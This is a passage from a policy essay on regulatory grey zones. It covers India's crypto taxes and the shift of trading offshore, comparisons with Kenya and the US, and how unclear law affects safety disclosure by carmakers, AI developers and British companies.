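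Users, firms and capital can move abroad separately, and some can move much more easily than others. A user can open a foreign account on a phone in a few minutes. A firm has to find new offices, bank accounts and visas, and may lose staff who refuse to go. Capital moves when investors back foreign companies instead of domestic ones, or when a company lists its shares elsewhere, as American cannabis companies did in Canada.

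### India's rules since 2018

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered the banks and other firms it supervises not to let anyone use the banking system for crypto trading, according to Chambers' legal guide *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026*. Indian exchanges could no longer take deposits by bank transfer. In response to this clear written order, ZebPay, one of the largest, closed its Indian exchange that September and set up in Malta, and a rival, Koinex, shut down the next year.

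In March 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the order as disproportionate, because the Reserve Bank had not shown that crypto trading had harmed any bank. The law then neither banned nor licensed the trade, and ZebPay returned. WazirX, another Indian exchange, handled about $43 billion in trades in 2021, according to *2026 India Crypto Offshore Trading Statistics*, a compilation by Avinash D. from the tax software company KoinX. Replacing the order with unclear law brought firms and users back to India.

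The 2022 budget introduced the 30 percent tax on gains and the limits on losses from 1 April. From 1 July it also required buyers or exchanges to withhold 1 percent of every sale above 10,000 rupees (about $120) as an advance payment of income tax. The finance minister insisted that none of this made the trade legal. Paying tax did not protect a trader from a later ban either. India's online gaming companies had been paying tax before they faced a ban in 2025.

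Officials also kept up informal pressure on payments. In April 2022 Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, launched in India and let customers pay through the country's instant payment system. It stopped accepting these payments within days, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, later blamed "informal pressure" from the Reserve Bank.

In March 2023 India's government extended its money-laundering law to crypto exchanges, including foreign ones with Indian customers. They now have to register with the finance ministry's Financial Intelligence Unit and check who their customers are. In December 2023 the unit sent notices to nine foreign exchanges that had not registered and asked the information technology ministry to block their websites. The blocks took effect the following month. Binance and KuCoin, two of the nine, then registered and regained access. Binance paid a fine of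 188 million rupees, about $2.25 million. By March 2025 the unit had registered 49 exchanges, four of them foreign, and in October 2025 it sent notices to 25 more foreign exchanges. Business Standard's *Parliamentary panel may recommend govt for action on monitoring crypto* (2026) reports that another 15 providers received notices in September 2026.

An exchange can be officially registered in an industry that the government describes as unregulated. *Same Coin, Many Regulators* (Reddy, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary exchange owner who complies with the rules almost everywhere except in the country where she operates.

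India's government has shown little sign of changing course since officials argued in 2025 that a full law would give crypto legitimacy. Deccan Chronicle reported that the Reserve Bank opposed legalization before parliament's finance committee in July 2026, citing bans in China and Qatar and strict regulation in Europe. A new income tax act, in force since 1 April 2026, kept the special tax rate on crypto, the limits on losses and the withholding, according to a Juris Corp note for Chambers.

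In early October 2026, a person familiar with the work of India's parliamentary finance committee expected its crypto report to recommend closer monitoring and wider consultations. Three weeks later, the committee included crypto-assets in its list of subjects for 2026–27, according to IANS's *Parliamentary panel on Finance selects 46 subjects* (2026). The industry then set up a self-regulatory body chaired by a retired senior civil servant (EconoTimes' *India's Crypto Industry Creates Self-Regulatory Body After July Panel Report* (2026)). As of early December 2026, the public record shows neither a crypto statute nor the discussion paper that the government has promised for years.

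### What the tax does to a trader

The 1 percent withholding hurts frequent traders most. Suppose a trader starts with 100,000 rupees and sells and rebuys fifty times while prices stay flat. Each sale leaves 99 percent of the previous amount, so the trader ends with 100,000 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60,500 rupees. The tax department holds the other 39,500 or so. A trader who owes no tax gets this back after filing a return, and so loses only the use of the money in the meantime. If the refund takes a year and the trader could have earned 10 percent on the money, that loss is about 4 percent of the starting capital.

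The withholding hardly affects someone who buys once and sells once. A professional market maker, who earns a tiny margin by constantly offering to buy and sell, cannot operate under it because 230 sales would tie up 90 percent of the capital. Without such firms, other traders face worse prices on Indian exchanges and have another reason to leave. Business Today (2026) reports that KoinX found capital tied up in a similar way when it analysed the records of nearly 700,000 Indian users. Refunds had become routine because the withholding applies whether or not a sale makes a profit.

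The rule on losses affects everyone who trades more than one coin. A trader who gains 50,000 rupees on one coin and loses 50,000 on another has no net profit but still owes 15,000 rupees, 30 percent of the gain, before a small surcharge. To break even after tax, a trader needs gains of about 143 rupees for every 100 rupees of losses.

A trader who uses a foreign exchange still legally owes the 30 percent tax. But most foreign exchanges don't withhold the 1 percent tax, which frees up capital, and don't report trades to the Indian authorities, which makes it easier to hide profits. A law declaring crypto trading legal would not remove either incentive.

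### How much trading moved

Estimates of the foreign share differ widely. The highest recent figure, 91.5 percent, comes from *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* (2025), published by a foundation linked to an Indian tax news service. Singh (2025), in *Indian Crypto Tax Rules Push 90% Trading Offshore, Costing Government Billions*, describes the report as backed by CoinDCX, a large Indian exchange that would benefit from the lower withholding rate the report recommends. KoinX put the share at about 73 percent. The Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi, has published figures of over 90 percent and over 60 percent for different periods. The first of these comes from *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* (Gautam, 2023), which acknowledges help with a survey from the Bharat Web3 Association, the industry's lobby group.

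| Estimate | Period | Foreign share | Main evidence | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam | July 2022 – July 2023 | Over 90% | Peer-to-peer trades and an industry survey | Industry body helped with the survey |
| Esya Centre's 2024 update | December 2023 – October 2024 | Over 60% | Similar methods, after India blocked nine exchanges | Earlier Esya work used industry data |
| KoinX | April 2024 – March 2025 | About 73% | Records of its own users | Sells crypto tax software |
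| *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* | October 2024 – October 2025 | 91.5% | Adverts on Binance, scaled up | Backed by an Indian exchange |

The 91.5 percent figure depends on several assumptions. The researchers collected adverts from Binance's peer-to-peer market, where individuals sell coins to each other for rupees while Binance holds the coins until the buyer pays. They multiplied the number of trades each seller had made by the average order size in the advert and got $176 billion. The same method gave $58 billion for May to December 2023, when Binance's own data showed $1.9 billion, so they divided the $176 billion by 31 and got $5.7 billion.

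They then multiplied by four, assuming that every dollar bought this way leads to four dollars of trading on the exchange, and divided by 0.4, because Binance received about 40 percent of Indian web visits to foreign exchanges. The result was $56.7 billion, or 4.88 trillion rupees. For trading on Indian exchanges they used 450 billion rupees, inferred from the tax the exchanges said they had withheld.

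The domestic figure is probably too low, but correcting it changes the foreign share little. The finance ministry reported 5.12 billion rupees of withholding for the year to March 2025, which implies 512 billion rupees of domestic trading and a foreign share of 90.5 percent. That year ended seven months before the period used for foreign trading. Errors in the foreign estimate could matter much more. Halving that estimate lowers the share to 84 percent, and leaving out the multiplication by four lowers it to 73 percent. The last figure matches KoinX's only by coincidence, since KoinX used a different method.

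KoinX's sample could be biased in either direction. People who buy tax software intend to report their trades, so the sample probably misses those who hide foreign accounts. It may also miss many purely domestic traders, because someone who trades only on one Indian exchange may not need the software.

The Esya Centre's lower figure seems to cover different trades. The Centre estimated foreign trading at 2.63 trillion rupees, so a 60 percent foreign share implies about 1.75 trillion rupees of domestic trading, three to five times the amount implied by official withholding figures. One possible explanation is that the domestic total included futures (contracts on a coin's future price), from which nobody withholds the 1 percent. The foreign share of spot trading (ordinary purchases and sales of coins) is therefore probably nearer the top of the published range.

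The share of people who moved is much smaller. Gautam estimated that three to five million users had shifted to foreign platforms (Kaushal, 2023, *Up to 5 million crypto users shifted to offshore trading platforms*). The tax department later counted nearly 39 million traders in India, so even five million would be about one in eight. If such a small group accounts for most of the volume, it probably includes the busiest traders, who lose the most from the withholding.

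Trading volume is also a poor measure of how much money left the country. If traders turned over their money fifty times in the year, about $1.1 billion would be enough to produce $56.7 billion of trading. In a peer-to-peer purchase, the buyer usually pays another person in India, so the rupees stay there even though the coins are held on a foreign platform. Meanwhile, foreign investors have put money into Indian exchanges. Coinbase, for example, invested in CoinDCX in October 2025 at a valuation of $2.45 billion.

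Blocking websites had little lasting effect. Esya Centre's *Taxes and Takedowns* (2024) found that peer-to-peer trading fell by 5 percent after India blocked the nine exchanges, then rose to almost five times its earlier level. Indian visits to the nine sites rose by 57 percent between January and October 2024, but some were lawful, since Binance and KuCoin had registered by then.

### The tax or the legal status

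The order of events in 2022 is the best evidence that the tax mattered more. The legal status of crypto did not change that year, but trading fell after each new tax measure. Indian exchanges lost 15 percent of their volume in the two months after the budget announcement and another 14 percent in the three months after the 30 percent tax began. After the withholding began in July, they lost up to 81 percent by October, according to Forkast's summary of a study by the Esya Centre (2022).

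Crypto prices were also falling worldwide that year. Between January and October 2022, volume fell by 97 percent on Indian exchanges and by 36 percent on foreign ones, so the global slump explains only part of the Indian fall. A comparison with Indonesia suggests that India's tax had a smaller effect. Between January–May 2022 and the same months of 2023, trading fell by 82 percent on India's four largest exchanges and by 77 percent in Indonesia, which means Indian volume fell by about a quarter relative to Indonesia's. But this comparison probably understates the effect of India's tax, because Indonesia had brought in its own, much lighter crypto tax in May 2022 and Indian trading had already begun to fall in the first period.

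After Coinbase's retreat, other exchanges also lost access to instant payments in the spring of 2022, which made it harder to get rupees into an Indian account. So some of the decline before July may reflect the Reserve Bank's hostility rather than the tax.

Futures provide a second test because their legal status is just as unsettled but the withholding does not apply to them. According to *Taxation of Digital Assets in India*, Indian exchanges have about half of the futures market but only about a tenth of the spot market. The paper concludes that this difference proves traders left to avoid tax, which is too strong, since futures attract different traders and may also escape the special 30 percent rate. The other half of futures trading takes place abroad even though there is no withholding to avoid, perhaps because large foreign exchanges offer better prices and more contracts, or because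 traders distrust a market that the government refuses to recognise.

The strongest evidence that legal status itself matters concerns founders and firms. Sandeep Nailwal, an Indian co-founder of the blockchain network Polygon, moved to Dubai in about 2020. In March 2022 he told Bloomberg that regulatory uncertainty made it unwise to expose the project to local risks. The new taxes cannot explain his move, because he left before they were introduced. Coinbase retreated from India over payments, not tax. Some Indian exchanges cut staff instead of moving them. CoinDCX laid off 12 percent of its employees in August 2023, about a year after the withholding tax began.

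A country can change its tax on crypto without changing crypto's legal status, as Kenya has done. A government can tax a fully licensed industry as heavily as one it merely tolerates, and India tolerated crypto for two years without any special tax. India's tax could still be seen as part of the ambiguity, because a government that won't ban an activity may use a heavy tax to discourage it. India's finance ministry said it wanted the withholding to deter speculation as well as make trades traceable.

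### Kenya changed the tax and the law separately

In September 2023, Kenya introduced a 3 percent tax on the full value of digital asset sales, whether or not the seller made a profit. At the time, no statute covered crypto trading, and the central bank had warned the public against it for years. A trader who sold and reinvested everything fifty times at unchanged prices would lose 78 percent of the starting capital to the tax.

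In July 2025 Kenya replaced this tax with a 10 percent duty on the fees that platforms charge. On a sale of 100,000 shillings through an exchange with a 0.1 percent fee, the tax fell from 3,000 shillings to 10. Parliament then passed a law, in force from November 2025, that divides the licensing of crypto businesses between the central bank and the capital markets regulator.

This sequence is almost ideal for separating the effect of tax from that of unclear legal status. If tax drives trading abroad, the foreign share should have risen after September 2023 and fallen after July 2025. If unclear status does, the main change should have come after November 2025. But there is no published monthly series of Kenyans' trading on local and foreign platforms. Kenya also had few local exchanges to lose, because many people already traded peer to peer on foreign platforms and paid with mobile money.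 The law did not bring immediate certainty, and weeks after it took effect, the two regulators said they had not yet licensed anyone.

### The United States kept the tax and disputed the status

The American case is nearly the reverse of India's. The Internal Revenue Service has treated crypto-assets as property since 2014, so ordinary capital gains rules apply. Tax on assets held for more than a year is 0, 15 or 20 percent, depending on income, and losses reduce the tax owed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, argued that many tokens were unregistered securities. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that Ripple, a payments company, had broken securities law by selling its token to institutions but not by selling it on exchanges. The tax treatment barely changed during these years, so it is hard to attribute any movement abroad to it.

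Some users and firms went abroad, mostly for particular products. Many token issuers refused American buyers. Some Americans used foreign platforms, and Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to offences that included serving them without proper anti-money-laundering controls. In May 2023 Coinbase opened an exchange in Bermuda for customers outside the United States. It kept its American headquarters and Nasdaq listing, so the dispute moved only part of its business abroad.

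Electric Capital, an American firm that invests in crypto companies, estimated in its 2024 developer report that the United States had 19 percent of the world's crypto developers, down from 38 percent in 2015. The total number of developers grew by about 39 percent a year, or roughly nineteenfold over the nine years, so the number of American developers still grew nearly tenfold. The American share fell mainly because growth was faster elsewhere, although clearer law might have kept more of that growth in the United States.

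India's figures make unclear law look even less important for developers. In the same report, India had 17 percent of all new crypto developers in 2024, more than any other country, despite its taxes and unsettled law. Writing open-source code involves no taxable sale, and a programmer in Bengaluru can work for a company registered in Dubai or Singapore. India may therefore be keeping the programmers while losing the companies and the profits and tax they would generate. Electric Capital's location data can't show whether this is happening, because it records where developers say they live, not who employs them.

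American policy has eased since 2025, but the law is only partly clearer. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025. In July Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers of stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar) to be licensed and to hold full reserves. Under the act, these tokens are not securities. A broader bill, the CLARITY Act, would divide oversight of other tokens between the SEC and the CFTC. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025, but it had not become law by August 2026, according to Business Standard's *US crypto Bill exposes India's virtual digital asset regulatory gap* (2026). If firms return because the SEC has stopped suing them, that would be evidence about the effect of leniency, not of clearer law. Stablecoin issuers are a better test of clarity, because the GENIUS Act set out their duties as well as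 permitting their business.

### What evidence would settle it

Better data on foreign trading should arrive soon, because crypto exchanges will report their foreign customers' trades to tax authorities under an international scheme. Many countries aim to begin sharing the data by 2027, and India's Central Board of Direct Taxes has published guidance on the reporting duties. The data could replace estimates scaled up from adverts with counts of trades, at least for exchanges that obey the rules in participating countries. The reporting will also make it harder to hide profits abroad, so some traders may return to Indian exchanges even if the tax rate and legal status stay the same.

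The cleanest test would be for India to cut the withholding from 1 percent to 0.01 percent and change nothing else. *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* assumes that domestic exchanges would then regain their estimated share of trading before July 2022, about 59 percent. That recovery would show that the withholding caused most of the movement. If the share stayed near 10 percent, traders would probably be staying abroad because of better prices there, the 30 percent tax or the unsettled law. India could then isolate the effect of the unsettled law by licensing exchanges without changing the tax.

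To track whether firms and staff move abroad, researchers would need to follow the same people and companies over time, recording where each founder lives, where the company is registered and where it pays its employees. Moves between March 2020 and January 2022 would be the most useful, because Indian crypto firms then faced unsettled law but not yet the special taxes. If their founders left at the same rate as founders of other Indian software companies, unclear law probably had little effect on their decisions to leave.

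## Whether unclear law reduces safety disclosure

The case for a regulatory grey zone depends on officials learning from it, and firms hold most of the information about a new product's hazards, tests and accidents. Critics expect unclear law to make firms hide that information. Others expect unlicensed firms to publish more of it to win customers' trust.

### Why a careful firm might stay silent

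The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that firms may publish their safety records even when no law requires it. Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay each firm a price equal to the score they expect it to have. If no firm publishes, customers assume a score of 50, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent firms average 25, so every firm above 25 gains by publishing too. This continues until only the very worst firms stay silent.

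This chain breaks if a published score can serve as evidence in court. Suppose a firm in breach pays a penalty *P*, but only if it has published the score that proves the breach. If nobody knows the legal limit, and it could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, a firm with score *s* has a (100 − *s*) percent chance of being in breach. On average, publishing is then worth

*s* − *P* × (100 − *s*) / 100

If all firms scoring below *s* stay silent, silence is worth *s*/2. Publishing and silence are worth the same to a firm scoring *s* when *s* = 100*P* / (50 + *P*), and only firms above that score publish. If the limit is known to be 50, only firms scoring above it publish, as long as the penalty is at least 25.

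| Penalty | Firms that publish, known limit of 50 | Firms that publish, unknown limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 67% |
| 60 | 50% | 45% |
| 200 | 50% | 20% |

Unclear law therefore reduces disclosure here only if the penalty is above 50. With smaller penalties it increases disclosure, because firms just below 50 no longer know that they are in breach. A clear but strict rule can also lead to less disclosure than an unclear one. With a known limit of 80 and a penalty of 60, only 20 percent of firms would publish.

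American aviation offers good evidence that fear of punishment keeps people quiet. In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme for pilots to report dangerous incidents, but it soon concluded that they would not confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots and removes their names. NASA has since received about two million reports. But the rules of flying were fairly clear throughout, so the scheme shows what happens when reports can't be used as evidence and is little help in judging the effect of unclear law.

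After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Binance and several other exchanges tried to win trust by publishing "proof of reserves", or evidence that they held their customers' coins. No regulator had required this. But these statements usually left out some or all of the exchange's debts, and each exchange chose what to show.

If firms mainly fear creating evidence against themselves, they should disclose least on legally disputed points and more once a court or statute protects them. If they mainly want trust, firms without legal status should publish more than licensed ones, and should publish less after they get a licence. One firm can do both. Since 2018, Tesla has published how many miles its cars travel per crash with its driver-assistance software on, while withholding its accounts of individual crashes.

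### How a label kept Tesla out of California's reports

Since 2014, California has required companies to hold a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads. Permit holders must report collisions and, each year, how far they drove and how often a person had to take over. State law excludes driver-assistance systems that need a human to control or watch over the car.

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars into service in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars did not count as autonomous because an engineer sat behind the wheel, ready to intervene. Within a week the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its test to Arizona, which did not require the reports that California required from permit holders.

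In late 2020 Tesla's lawyers told California's motor vehicle department that a new city-driving feature, which Tesla was releasing to some customers, was only driver assistance because the driver had to supervise it. Tesla reported no autonomous miles in California for that year, while Waymo, Google's sister company, reported about 629,000 miles and 21 takeovers. In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering its acceptance of this argument after seeing videos of dangerous driving.

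Under California's law, a system's category depended largely on what its maker told drivers to do, so a company could avoid the reporting duty by telling customers to keep watching the road. The law was not especially vague. The missing reports would also have been flawed, because each company decided for itself which takeovers to count.

### The 2021 crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, does not approve cars or their software before sale. It can investigate defects and order recalls, but it needs to know about crashes first. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), its older early-warning reports came only quarterly and did not identify cars with driver assistance. Carmakers had to report a death only if somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect.

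In June 2021 NHTSA ordered named companies to report certain crashes. The order covered automated driving, in which the system does all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), companies had to report a Level 2 crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, opened an airbag, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or left a vehicle needing a tow. The order did not change the legal status of the software, so it is a test of whether a narrow reporting duty can work on its own.

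By 15 May 2022, 12 companies had reported 392 Level 2 crashes. Only 98 of the reports recorded how badly anyone was hurt, and six of those crashes were fatal. According to Deseret News, Tesla reported 273 of the 392 crashes, Honda 90 and Subaru 10, leaving 19 for the other nine companies. By NHTSA's count, companies also reported 130 crashes involving automated driving.

Tesla's cars send crash data back to the company, while other makers often learn of a crash only if the owner complains, so Tesla's high number of reported crashes does not show that its software was more dangerous. The order also never required companies to report how far their cars had travelled with the system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports.

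The reports helped the regulator act. NHTSA used them in its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which it had opened in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Legislators had not settled how to regulate the software at the time, and they still have not.

### How the regulator loosened the order

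NHTSA eased its crash-reporting order in 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recalls that early that year some observers had expected the new administration to repeal it. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needs a tow. They have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one, and no longer file monthly reports when they have nothing to report. A company that fails to report still risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

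NHTSA expects these and other changes to cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It explained that its staff often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after particularly noteworthy crashes. Those companies knew they would have to file a report within a day, so their disclosures were not clearly voluntary.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for three more years. One commenter had asked it to drop Level 2 systems, which would have ended about 3,700 reports a year. NHTSA refused, writing in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the reports had informed numerous investigations. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw.

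### What the public and the carmakers do not see

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was on a road the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had filed about 85 percent of the industry's reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and withheld the written account in 99.9 percent of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of theirs.

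NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* tells companies to keep confidentiality requests narrow. But a properly filed request takes effect until the agency's chief counsel rules on it, so a company can withhold everything from the public at first with little downside. The regulator can read the full reports, but journalists have to match the remaining details, such as the city, month and time, with local news. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, the most in any month, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths that an investigation had linked to the software.

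Unclear law is a poor explanation for Tesla's secrecy because Tesla's competitors face the same law and publish their accounts of crashes. Tesla has more to lose from disclosure, though, since it has far more crashes on file. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, one of its driver-assistance packages. Tesla argues that competitors could exploit the data. Formal approval does not guarantee openness either. European countries approve such systems before sale, but the Dutch file on Tesla's software is closed to the public (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

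Ford publishes its accounts of crashes but may not know that a crash has happened. In March 2024, a Ford using the company's hands-free system, BlueCruise, hit a stationary car in Philadelphia, and two people died. The Ford began an emergency call about two seconds after the impact, but the company learned of the crash a month later, from the NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator. It learned of another fatal crash, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks afterwards. The NTSB found that one of Ford's data programs had recorded the San Antonio car until six seconds before the impact, but that the company's programs did not transmit signs of a crash, such as an airbag opening.

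Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that a carmaker has to report only the crashes it has "notice" of. A company that collects less data therefore has less to report. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that firms obliged to publish whatever they find have less reason to look. There is no evidence that Ford designed its data programs to avoid reporting. NHTSA replied that "notice" includes information from any source, which is true but does not oblige anyone to look. In April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to alert their makers to reportable crashes.

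All of these gaps come from the wording of the duty. NHTSA could require crash alerts, collect mileage and reject blanket requests for secrecy without deciding whether driver-assistance software needs approval before sale. So the duty has worked reasonably well for the regulator but much less well for the public.

Tesla's cars may soon provide a useful comparison. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. A car without controls can't rely on a supervising driver, so Tesla has to report Cybercab crashes under the stricter rules for automated driving. Those rules still cover crashes in which a vehicle needs a tow, and many that cause only property damage.

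### Training data and copyright

AI developers train their models on text and images, much of it copyrighted. If a court finds this illegal, a list of sources is evidence against the developer. In February 2023 Meta published a paper that listed the training data for its first Llama model, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors sued Meta that July and cited the list in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the data only as coming from publicly available sources. That lawsuit probably didn't cause the change, because Meta must have written most of the paper before it was filed, but authors had already sued another developer, OpenAI, in June.

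On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that includes the administration's view that training on copyrighted work is lawful. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first official publication to state that view. The administration acknowledges that others disagree and recommends that Congress leave the matter to the courts while the lawsuits continue. Developers can take some reassurance from the administration's position, although judges are free to ignore it.

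The best record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports |
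| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | Researchers revised the questions |

The averages are a poor guide to the trend because the method and the developers covered changed between editions, so the details of the 2024 edition are more useful. On average, each developer gave the researchers new information on about 17 questions, which fits the idea that firms disclose to win trust. But most still disclosed little or nothing about the copyright status of their data, who could access it, or the workers who had prepared it. In 2025, training data was again among the subjects developers were most secretive about.

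Fear of lawsuits would explain why firms have become more open in general but not about copyright. Trade secrecy would also explain why they don't disclose their data sources, but it explains less well why they don't say whether the material is under copyright. Some developers may not know whether it is, because they copied billions of web pages without checking who owned them.

Favourable rulings have not removed the risk. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on whether training itself was lawful. But the judge in Anthropic's case held that this did not excuse the company's library of pirated books, which led to the $1.5 billion settlement. Developers may therefore feel safer about training but still have good reason to hide where they got their copies of the works.

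The EU requires disclosure even though some copyright disputes are unresolved. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025. The duty began the following month for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must name the main public datasets they used and list the most heavily copied websites, generally the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. They do not have to list individual works, so the summary can help a newspaper find out whether a developer copied its site, but an author may learn nothing about a particular book.

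California has required a broader description of training data since January 2026, including whether any of it is under copyright. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law just before it took effect. The White House framework asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress does, California's requirement might end while the copyright question remains open.

### British companies mention AI risk but rarely explain it

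Company law can also set broad disclosure requirements. British companies must describe their principal risks in their annual reports, but the law largely lets them decide which risks to include and how much detail to give. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. Most of these companies use AI but do not develop it.

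The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports were substantive, meaning they explained how the harm might come about and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A statement that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" did not qualify. Jaworski and Sutton checked the relevant passages by hand and found actual incidents in only four reports from the whole period.

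The gap between the number of reports that mention AI risk and the number that discuss it in substance has grown mainly because more reports mention it. Since 2023, about a tenth of the reports that mention AI risk have been substantive, so detailed disclosure has grown from a tiny base at roughly the same rate as vague disclosure. The measure is also approximate. Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages from large companies, all labeled by one person, and they warn that the line between moderate and substantive passages is subjective.

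Liability is only one of the study's four explanations for the vague statements about AI risk in companies' annual reports. Specific statements might expose a company to lawsuits or alarm its investors. But annual reports may encourage cautious language, boards may know little about their own AI systems, and some companies may mention the risk just to show regulators that they are aware of it. The text of the reports can't show which explanation is right, and the study does not compare companies facing clear and unclear law.

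The British duty leaves far more to the company's judgment than the crash order does. A carmaker has to decide whether an airbag opened, while a board has to decide what counts as a principal risk and how much to reveal about it. This difference may explain the quality of disclosure better than the product's legal status does, and it matters for lawmakers now writing incident-reporting rules for AI.

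### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from a change in how courts or officials may use a disclosure, while everything else stayed the same. For example, NHTSA could promise not to use the written crash accounts as evidence when it seeks penalties. If companies then wrote longer and franker accounts, fear of providing evidence had probably been holding them back. If NHTSA instead published every account and companies wrote less, that would also point to fear, though possibly of competitors.

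Researchers could compare what a developer publishes about the same model's training data in Europe and in the United States. A fuller European summary would show the effect of Europe's disclosure duty. If an American appeals court then ruled clearly in developers' favour, their responses might reveal why they had published less in the United States. Developers who had feared lawsuits would probably start listing their sources there too, while those protecting trade secrets probably would not.

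Britain may also provide a test. For financial years starting in 2026, its corporate governance code asks boards to declare whether their most important internal controls worked. The code does not apply to companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms. Because only 6.4 percent of AIM reports mentioned AI risk in 2025, compared with 57.8 percent on the main market, researchers would have to compare the change in each group's disclosure. They would also have to check whether the new declarations give any detail about AI.

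## Whether toleration makes later law easier or harder

Supporters expect toleration to teach officials what to write into law, while critics fear it will give an industry time to grow strong enough to dictate the terms. The best evidence comes from industries that a government tolerated for years before it had to decide what to do about them.

### Companies that plan to change the law

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by the American law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes what critics fear. They use the term for companies whose business plan depends on changing the law. Such a company starts where the law is unclear or even against it, grows until a ban would anger too many people, and then asks its customers to lobby for it. Uber, the ride-hailing company, is one of their main examples.

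Uber and its rivals got much of what they wanted from California. In November 2012 the state commission that regulates chauffeured cars fined Uber and two competitors $20,000 each for operating without permits. Within months it let them carry on while it wrote rules, and in September 2013 it created a new kind of licence for them. They had to check drivers' criminal records, carry $1 million of insurance and report data about their trips, and Uber later paid $7.6 million for failing to hand over some of that data. Ride-hailing with private cars was little more than a year old when the state legalized it, well before it was too big to ban.

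New York is closer to the pattern that Pollman and Barry describe. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of the app companies' fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed customers long waits and invited them to email the city. The city dropped the plan and commissioned a study. But in August 2018 the city council stopped issuing most new licences for a year. By then the number of for-hire cars had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, so the city was restricting a larger industry than the one it had failed to limit in 2015.

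New York City had already required ride-hailing companies to submit trip records, and economists used these to estimate that 85 percent of app drivers earned less than a proposed minimum of $17.22 an hour. The city adopted that minimum in December 2018. Drivers had also begun to campaign against the companies, and several had killed themselves that year. It is hard to say how much the records, the campaign and the deaths each contributed to the pay rule, but the rule at least depended on the records.

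Ride-hailing companies sometimes overcame local defeats through state law. In 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum campaign against fingerprint checks for drivers in Austin, Texas. They lost by 56 to 44 percent and left the city. A year later the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that overrode Austin's rules, and both companies returned.

### Dutch coffee shops and the back door

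The first Dutch coffee shop opened in Utrecht in 1968, and customers had to knock to get in, according to van Ooyen-Houben's *The Dutch Coffee Shop System, Tensions and Benefits*. After parliament separated cannabis from more dangerous drugs in 1976, shops spread across the country, and by 1995 there were 1,100 to 1,200. In 1991 prosecutors set national conditions for toleration, taken from rules that had developed in practice, first in Amsterdam. Supporters of toleration expect governments to learn from practice in this way.

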